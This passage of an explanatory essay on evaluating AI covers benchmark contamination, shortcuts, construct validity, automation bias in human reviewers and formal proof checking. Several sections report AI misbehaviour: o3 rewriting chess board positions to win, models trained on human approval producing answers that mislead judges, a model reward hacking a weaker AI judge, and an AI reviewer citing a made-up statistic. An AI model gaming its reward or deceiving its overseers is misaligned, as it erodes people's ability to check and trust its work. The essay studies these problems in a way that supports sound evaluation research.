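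OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original human repair or details of the problem statement word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number, and got the line numbers right. In another case, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that introduced the setting.

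These results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much of their scores came from memory. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where it publishes its own runs.

### Who else took the exam

OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, a qualifying exam for American lawyers. This put it at about the 90th percentile, while the earlier GPT-3.5 scored 213, at about the 10th. A reader could easily conclude that GPT-4 outscored 90% of the people who become lawyers.

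*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises Martínez's 2023 objection that the 90th percentile came from a comparison with February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than test-takers in general.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people take the exam in July and 300 of them score above 298. In February, 400 people take it. A hundred are first-timers who do as well as the July group, so 30 of them score above 298. The other 300 are retaking the exam, and only 10 of them score above 298. A score of 298 then beats 90% of the February group but only 70% of the July group.

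Martínez's objection doesn't affect GPT-4's score of 298, and he confirmed its result of about 76% on the multiple-choice part. OpenAI's claim about the exam still holds, but the comparison with people looks weaker.

Even a fair percentile on the bar exam would not show that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job. The exam is useful for people partly because, in our experience, those who pass can usually also do things it doesn't test, such as noticing that a client has left something out. A language model might pass and lack those other abilities, so an evaluator has to test them separately.

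### Right answers from the wrong cues

Early in the 20th century, crowds watched a horse called Clever Hans appear to answer arithmetic questions by stamping his hoof. Hans was responding to signals that people gave without knowing it, and he could not answer when he couldn't see the face of the person asking. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes the signal as his trainer's breathing out, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) as the questioner's facial expression.

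Machine-learning researchers use the name of the horse Clever Hans for systems that rely on shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the test but is unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) calls such systems "Clever Hans predictors".

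Suppose many of the horse pictures in a photograph collection come from one agency, which prints its name in the corner. A network trained on the collection could learn to identify horse pictures by detecting the name. It would do well even on photographs it had never seen, as long as they came from the same collection, so a search for contamination would find nothing. To expose the shortcut, an evaluator could crop the name out of the horse pictures, or paste it onto a picture of a car and see whether the network labels the car a horse.

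Summerfield and colleagues compare recent AI research with a much larger scientific failure, the attempts by several teams in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She might have composed a new phrase for a new object, or she might have signed "water" because she saw water and then "bird" because she saw a bird. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the researchers had no estimate of how often apt combinations would occur by chance.

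The psychologist Herbert Terrace had also hoped to find language in apes, but he recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. When he watched the videos, he saw the trainers unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Nim could have produced it without language, by making signs for things he liked, more or less at random, until somebody gave him what he wanted. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

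Studies of whether AI models secretly pursue goals of their own offer a comparison. Summerfield and colleagues criticize many of these studies for relying on striking anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In one study of how often models cheat at chess, researchers counted unexpected moves as cheating if they might have been intended to confuse the opponent, but a model that plays badly also makes unexpected moves. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, something a bad player wouldn't do by accident.

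The comparison fits benchmarks less well, because a benchmark counts failures as well as successes, as Terrace did. But to explain Nim's signs, Terrace also had to look at what the trainers were doing.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Even a test free of contamination and shortcuts can measure something narrower than the ability it is named after. The degree to which a test measures that ability is called its construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and only 53% gave any evidence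 that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, and those may be better or worse.

One example is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle the same problems with awkward numbers, even though both seem to count as "mathematical reasoning".

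Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems. They judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but less clearly a valid test of logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. They noted that scores were significantly lower on similar new questions written by other researchers, probably because of contamination.

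Even real tasks can have a scoring rule that is too narrow. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR recruited four programmers who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed AI-written repairs that had passed the automatic tests and said they would not accept many of them into the official software. The review covered only 95 of the 500 tasks, from three of the twelve projects. Still, passing the tests is clearly different from being good enough to use, and the benchmark measures only whether a repair passes.

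People also say that a model "can" do something without saying how often it succeeds. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, their average score fell to 86%.

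Requiring several right answers in a row lowers a model's score, just as exact-match scoring does with long answers. If mistakes are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time on one try will be right four times in a row about 89% of the time. The two figures are consistent, but the lower one matters more to someone who wants to leave the model unsupervised.

The questions were also unusual. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a panel of five had got it wrong in four tries and a failure would look absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The exam is good for finding weak points, but its results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

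### Morgan's canon and unfamiliar minds

In the 19th century, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that people who study animals should not explain a behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would explain it fairly. This rule is known as Morgan's canon. For example, the horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's faces, which is a simpler process. An evaluator applying the canon to AI should rule out memory, shortcuts and luck before crediting a model with reasoning.

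This is good advice about what to test first, but it is less reliable as a rule about what to believe, because the explanation that credits a model with less ability isn't always simpler or more probable. Suppose a model can add any two three-digit numbers. To do this from memory, it would have to store the sums of 810,000 pairs, whereas the method that children learn needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. If the training data contained a few thousand of the sums and the model gets nearly all 810,000 right, it is much more likely to have learned some general method.

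A common objection to the canon is that it is biased against minds unlike our own. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) criticise current AI research rather than the canon, but their argument supports the objection. They write that researchers often question whether a language model's success reflects a real ability, but hardly ever question whether its failure reflects the lack of one. If we look for simple explanations only of successes, our mistakes will all be underestimates of the model's abilities.

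Millière and Rathkopf also describe "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model's solution can't be general if it differs from a person's. A model might add numbers by a method no human uses and still get every sum right. They would not call a model competent at addition if it only looked up memorised sums, because it couldn't handle new ones. They judge a method by how far it works beyond familiar cases, which an evaluator can test without deciding whether the method is "higher" or "lower".

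A defender of the canon could agree with all of this and still insist on ruling out memory first. Both sides would then run the same experiments, as long as they also ran them on failures.

### Low scores that have simpler explanations

A failure is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if a model that had the ability would probably have passed. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a task, then gives it a test that 90% of able models pass and 5% of unable ones pass. A failure would lower the chance to about 10%. But if the required answer format makes 60% of models fail regardless of their ability, a failure would lower the chance only to about 40%.

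Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is what somebody does on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who knows the subject but fails the exam because of nerves. A language model can likewise have a capacity and still fail a test of it.

A model can fail a test because of how the question is asked, even if it has the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments in which Hu and Frank tested models' ability to distinguish grammatical sentences like "Every child has studied" from ungrammatical ones like "Every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked which sentence was better than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each. Judging sentences is a different task from producing correct ones, and many fluent speakers would struggle to explain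 their grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of whether models can track other people's false beliefs. A model that can't reply in the required format may still give a higher probability to the right ending of a test story than to a wrong one.

Comparisons with people can be unfair too. In a study by Lakretz and colleagues, people did better than language models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than in the human test.

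A model may also need more computation than a test allows. Many language models do much better on mathematical problems if they can write out intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that processes a sentence repeatedly before choosing a word. In one sentence, somebody put glow sticks into jars to make lamps, but had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big. After more rounds, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Somebody who tested it with only a few rounds would have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem.

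Limits on answer length can make an ability seem to collapse. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs, n discs take at least 2^n − 1 moves. Suppose each move takes ten tokens to write and a model can write at most 100,000 tokens. It can list all 8,191 moves for 13 discs, but not the 16,383 moves for 14. Its score will drop from 100% to zero at 14 discs even if it can apply the method perfectly. An evaluator could test for this by asking for a short program that prints the moves.

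There are limits to defending a model by attributing its failure to something other than the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat average human performance on letter puzzles, such as working out how ABC becomes ABE and applying the same change to MNO. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool.

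Both readings are possible, but a defender could explain away any failure this way, so the counting explanation needs its own test. If counting is the obstacle, models should do badly when asked only to count positions, and should recover on the puzzles when given a tool that counts for them. If they still fail with the tool, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation looks better. Either way, the failures matter to anyone who plans to use the model without the tool.

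Sometimes a model fails a task because the test is faulty. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. Those faulty tasks alone number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, whereas Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contained errors. The tests for one task required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. o3's failures on the faulty tasks are very weak evidence of how well it programs.

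Later models passed most of the faulty tasks anyway. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in first place with 97%. If that score covers all 500 tasks with their original tests, the model failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have memorized the original repairs or become good at guessing what such tests check. The faults that made an older model look less capable than it was may therefore inflate the newer model's score.

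Changes to the testing setup can also raise a model's score. When Epoch AI upgraded the tools, token limits and software environment it used for this benchmark in February 2026, scores rose significantly. The models were the same, so the earlier scores had understated what they could do.

Finally, people may hold a model to a standard that humans don't meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. We put a person's grammatical slip in a long sentence down to tiredness, but we may decide that a model that makes the same slip never learned the rule.

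*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) mentions the Moses illusion, in which people overlook a false assumption in a question about something familiar. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. We don't conclude from this mistake that they don't know the story, and we shouldn't conclude it about a model that makes the same mistake, unless the model also gives the wrong answer when asked directly who built the ark.

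### A checklist for scores

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 90% of 200 published pharmacy exam questions correctly, and says that the model knows more about medicines than most pharmacists. An evaluator can make six checks, and their order matters because comparing the model's score with pharmacists' scores is pointless if the model had memorized the answers.

1. Search the training data for the questions, the answers and close copies of either. If 60 of the 200 questions turn up, the evaluator should report the score on the other 140 separately. If none turn up, memory becomes a less likely explanation, although a search for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations. Outsiders who can't see the training data can give the model the first half of a question and ask for the rest. A model that recites it has seen it, but one that can't may have seen it too.

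2. Write fresh questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model gets about 90% of 200 new questions right, it didn't need to remember the old ones. If it gets 78%, the fall is too large to be a plausible accident, but the new questions might simply be harder. The evaluator should give both sets to pharmacists who have seen neither. If their scores also fall by 12 points, the questions explain the difference. If theirs stay level, contamination is the likeliest cause.

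3. Change the wording, and details that shouldn't matter, such as patients' names and the order of the options. A large fall suggests a shortcut. A few changed answers are normal, and they go both ways. In tests of 21 models for *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), the typical model's results on GSM8K included right answers that turned wrong in at least one rewording (18% of them) and wrong answers that turned right in at least one (64%). The original result disagreed with the result for most wordings on only about 3% of questions, so the overall score was more stable than the individual answers.

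4. Find out what a very simple method would score. The evaluator could always choose the most common answer or the longest option, or give the model the options without the question. If that alone scores 60%, a score of 90% is less impressive than it looked. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of questions about images, giving the most common answer every time would score 27.5% on the fourth question in each series and 41.4% on the fifth, without any need to see the image. The researchers had intended the fifth question to be harder, yet every model scored higher on it. The intended order of difficulty reappeared only when they corrected for the baseline. For example, a model that scored 50% on the fourth question and 55% on the fifth would have covered 31% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score on the fourth, but only 23% on the fifth.

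5. Compare the model with people who answer the same questions under the same conditions. The pharmacists should be a fair sample of the profession, without an excess of people who have just failed the exam, and both sides should get the same instructions, examples and reference books. For *CIVI* (2026), a benchmark of questions about civic information, people and models answered the same 150 questions. The people got 139 right, and the best model got 116. If the pharmacists average 85% on questions that are new to both sides and the model gets 90%, the developer can say that it beats the average pharmacist on this kind of exam question. The claim about "most pharmacists" needs the full spread of their scores, and the claim about knowing medicines needs other tests as well.

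6. Repeat the whole test several times. If the model gets 90% each time and misses the same 20 questions, it has a stable weakness, and the evaluator should look for what those questions have in common. If it misses a different 20 each time, it can probably answer nearly all of them, but nobody should rely on any single answer. Repetition also shows whether a difference between two models is real. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), researchers paired 30 solvable problems with flawed versions that a good engineer should reject. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23 of the flawed versions in one run, 26 in another and 29 in a third. The researchers had also found two gaps between newer models and older ones. When they ran the comparisons again about a day later, only one of the gaps was still there.

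## Reviewing outputs that the reviewer cannot follow

A benchmark comes with an answer key or a set of automatic tests, but much of what people ask AI systems to write has neither. A reviewer has to read the legal brief, the diagnosis or the 2,000-line program and decide whether it is right. The share of outputs the reviewer approves may then become the system's reported accuracy.

Suppose a system produces 200 outputs and 140 are right, so its true accuracy is 70%. A reviewer passes 95% of the right outputs (133) and 40% of the wrong ones (24). The 40% is her false acceptance rate. She passes 157 outputs in all, so the measured accuracy is 78.5%.

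The next 200 outputs are longer and more technical. Again, 140 are right, and she still passes 95% of those, but she now passes 42 of the 60 wrong ones (70%). Measured accuracy rises to 87.5%. The system seems to have improved by nine points, but only because its mistakes are harder to spot. This can happen even if she never thinks of the system as intelligent.

The outputs she approved were also less likely to be right in the second batch (76%, or 133 of 175) than in the first (85%, or 133 of 157).

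### Missing what the machine missed, and following it when it is wrong

One reason for a high false acceptance rate is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow the machine's advice without checking it or despite information that contradicts it. A lawyer using AI to review a contract might overlook a missing clause because the AI didn't mention it, or approve an interest rate that the AI got wrong even though the correct rate is in the file.

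Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate.

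The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Almost a quarter followed it all six times.

The students who used the aid underestimated its accuracy, putting it at 82% when it gave correct instructions 94% of the time. People can therefore rely on a machine too much without overrating it, which makes automation bias different from the ELIZA effect. The aid was still useful, since the students who used it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others.

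Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this kind of research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found automation bias in both experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial that tested whether training in AI protects doctors from this bias. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

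The doctors with the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The doctors with the planted errors also got their first-choice diagnosis right less often (76.1% against 90.5%). According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted the AI, with little difference between the groups.

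The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases. If the planted errors had an effect only in the three cases that contained them, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points. But every doctor in the trial could consult the AI, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have done better without it.

Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and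 45.5%. A 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a smaller effect. Residents chose the right management in 84.0% of written cases when the AI's risk estimate was right and 67.3% when it was wrong, and those early in their training were the most affected.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors first answered questions about skin conditions on their own. They then saw an AI's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and gave a final answer. With the AI's help, their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

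In 48 cases, the doctor's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may simply have been more plausible. Still, a doctor who has read a source probably feels that she has checked the AI's answer, even when it is wrong.

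Pathologists did much better in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomized trial in which each pathologist worked both with and without AI. Accuracy got worse after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so the pathologists had few chances to be misled. The harm from automation bias depends on both how often the system is wrong and how readily people follow it. The trial in Pakistan had errors in half of its cases, so it shows how doctors respond to mistakes but not how often they would encounter them at work.

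### Why harder outputs get less scrutiny

People defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify, according to research summarized in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The example of the 200 outputs fits this pattern. A reviewer may miss a mistake because she doesn't recognize it or because she doesn't look for it.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) separates these two possibilities in simulated reviews of briefs for clients. When reviewers had the true share of drafts with a defect (30%), they checked the source material at least once in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When they had a false share of 3%, they did not check the source material in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. Across the experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in every review where they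 looked up a line that exposed it.

A manager who overestimates a system's reliability may check its outputs less, find fewer mistakes, and conclude that his estimate was right. To guard against this, an evaluator can record which facts each reviewer looked up, as well as what the reviewer decided.

### Training a model on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. If people approve of some wrong answers because they sound right, the training could teach a model to produce more of them.

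Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes and could consult the story. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

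The models' outputs were hardly more correct after training, but people approved of them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On the programming task, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. With the first reward model, people misjudged 58.5% of the story answers after training, which is worse than chance.

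Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after the training (558 seconds on average, up from 540). But the incorrect programs had become harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Students who couldn't follow a program had to rely on a few simple tests of their own, which many of the wrong programs passed. In one example, the later program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier program was also wrong, but was easier to read and passed 58.3%.

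In Wen and colleagues' study, less readable outputs coincided with more false acceptance. But they didn't vary readability separately, so we can't tell how much of the increase poor readability caused.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious faults in the training. The reward model for the story task was not given the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. The language model was given such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it, so it could learn to be persuasive but could hardly learn to be right.

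When they repeated one version of the story experiment with a newer language model and gave both models the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, but found that it had cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited the programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the part of Wen and colleagues' experiment that used human judges. Those judges did accept more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in practice.

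A later experiment at Google DeepMind avoids this fault because the judge saw the whole problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker Gemini model that judged whether each final answer was correct. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement. As training continued, the weaker model approved more solutions while fewer of them were correct.

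Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, the same model trained to argue against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, up from 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near the peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%. But the critic could mislead the judge too. It won almost every case by writing long critiques until the researchers capped the length.

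The judge in this experiment was an AI model, and people might react differently. But replacing human reviewers with AI ones doesn't solve the problem. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI system assessed criticisms of papers from the Nature family of journals. It accepted 13 criticisms that both human experts rejected, all written in precise-sounding technical language. It justified one of these decisions by citing an impossible confidence interval that it appears to have made up.

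### Judging a translation beside the original

Giving reviewers the source material may not be enough if that material is hard to follow. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 306 people to rate an AI translation system. The system supposedly translated an English text into Chinese and back into English, so participants could compare the result with the original on the same screen.

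The researchers had prepared the results in advance. ChatGPT-4 wrote an easy paraphrase of each text, and a researcher revised it to restore what the paraphrase left out. Some participants saw simple stories, and others saw passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. The table gives the overlap in content words between the original and the result, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average ratings out of 7.

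| Text and version | Word overlap with the original | Rated quality | Rated intelligence of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple story, easy version | 0.38 | 5.27 | 5.81 |
| Simple story, faithful version | 0.71 | 5.85 | 6.21 |
| *Meditations*, easy version | 0.14 | 5.21 | 5.64 |
| *Meditations*, faithful version | 0.45 | 5.23 | 5.54 |

People gave the faithful version higher ratings for the simple stories. They rated the two versions of the *Meditations* almost the same, although the easy one had lost much more of the original. They also rated the system behind each of those two versions as about equally intelligent.

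The most obvious explanation is that people couldn't check the translation against a difficult original. But the question asked participants to rate the translation's overall quality, and some may have noticed the missing content and still preferred the easier text. Mao and colleagues used only two texts of each kind, which also differed in genre and period. They also collected the ratings of the easy and faithful versions at different times between 2023 and 2025, when people's expectations of AI were changing.

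An evaluator could avoid much of this ambiguity by asking narrower questions. Unlike "How good is this translation?", the question "Which of these six points from the original are missing?" has a right answer, so it also measures how well the reviewer is reading.

### Correcting the measured accuracy

If an evaluator knows how often a reviewer passes right and wrong outputs, she can work out the system's true accuracy. The measured rate has two parts:

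measured rate = true accuracy × true acceptance rate + (1 − true accuracy) × false acceptance rate

The true acceptance rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer passes, which was 95% in the example. Rearranging gives:

true accuracy = (measured rate − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

For the first batch of 200 outputs, this is (0.785 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.70. For the second, it is (0.875 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.70, so the apparent improvement disappears.

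To estimate the two acceptance rates, the evaluator can collect outputs she knows are right, perhaps because several experts have checked them without a time limit. She plants an error in half of them and mixes them all into the reviewer's ordinary work. The share of altered outputs the reviewer passes estimates the false acceptance rate, and the share of unaltered outputs the reviewer passes estimates the true acceptance rate. She has to repeat this whenever the outputs change. If she had kept the old figure of 40% for the second batch, the formula would have given an accuracy of 86%.

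The planted errors also have to be about as hard to find as the system's own. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts detected 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors, and 55% of four-point errors, so their false acceptance rate could be anywhere from 45% to 71%, depending on which errors the researchers planted. If the evaluator in the example planted conspicuous errors and measured a false acceptance rate of 50% when the real rate was 70%, she would estimate the system's accuracy at 83%.

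Planted errors should include omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. An evaluator who planted only false statements would not have found this weakness.

Litvak's result also suggests using several reviewers, since they don't all miss the same errors. But he didn't count false alarms, and a reviewer who objects to every sentence will find every error. The formula therefore also needs the true acceptance rate.

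Chance error in the false acceptance rate can make the accuracy estimate very imprecise. Suppose the evaluator plants 50 errors and the reviewer passes 35 of them. The estimated false acceptance rate is 70%, with a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 13 percentage points. Even if the other two rates are exact, the system's accuracy could be between about 38% and 80%. With 500 planted errors, that range narrows to between 64% and 74%.

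The correction is least reliable when the outputs are hardest to follow, because the formula divides by the difference between the reviewer's acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs, and that difference shrinks as she understands less. A reviewer who accepts 95% of both will report 95% accuracy for any system, and no formula can recover the system's true accuracy from her decisions. The evaluator then needs a check that doesn't depend on the reviewer's understanding.

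### Checks that work without understanding

Games provide one check on outputs that a reviewer cannot follow. In the second game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo surprised the professional commentators with move 37, and some thought at first that it might be a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the move became famous as an example of machine creativity.

A strong player can win a game despite a bad move, so AlphaGo's win does not show that move 37 was good, although people often say it does. AlphaGo's four wins in five games are good evidence that it could beat Lee. One could test the move by having strong programs play many games from that position, some with move 37 and some with the alternative that professionals expected. In the fourth game, AlphaGo again played moves that looked strange, but those were mistakes, and it lost.

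Mathematics has a stricter check. If somebody writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program called a proof checker can test whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The person running the checker doesn't need to understand the proof.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, proving that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force. In October, the company published a computer-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with its size. A reader who can't follow a line of either proof can still know that the theorem is true, because the false acceptance rate that made human review so unreliable is practically zero for computer-checked proofs.

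A proof checker establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Somebody still has to read that statement and check that it matches the announcement, though this is usually much easier than reading the proof. For example, the words "under a smooth outside force" matter because the claim that the same thing can happen with no outside force is a different theorem. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of that theorem in November.

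The check also doesn't show how many attempts failed. *Live Science* reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. If 10,000 agents work independently and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%, although any particular agent almost certainly fails. The capability is real and valuable, but it belongs to the whole system, including the checker that picks out the successful attempt, so someone with one agent and no checker doesn't have it.

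Checking a proof also doesn't show how much people helped to produce it. Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but the answer affects how much of the mathematics we should credit to the AI. Evaluators would need prompts, logs and dates to settle the question.

A system's success on one problem is limited evidence that it will solve the next. An evaluator who wants to know how general the ability is should choose a set of unsolved problems in advance and count how many the system solves within a fixed budget. Many tasks can't be checked this way, because nobody can state formally what makes, for example, a legal brief or a treatment plan right.

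A proof that people can't follow isn't necessarily deep. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of the original, so some of what made the original hard to read was evidently unnecessary.

### Text that nobody can read

People sometimes take output as a sign of intelligence even when it makes no sense to anyone. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained programs to negotiate over how to share books, hats and balls. When two programs practised against each other, their messages drifted into repetitive strings of English words, such as "to me" several times in a row. Some news reports described this as a secret language and said the researchers had shut the programs down in alarm.

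The programs' language became hard to follow because their training rewarded good deals but not normal English. The researchers wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training to keep the language intelligible.

The repeated words might still have carried information, such as how many balls a program was asking for. One could test this by shuffling the words in the messages and checking whether the deals got worse. If they did, the messages were helping the programs negotiate, though a code for numbers of balls would be no more sophisticated than a tally.

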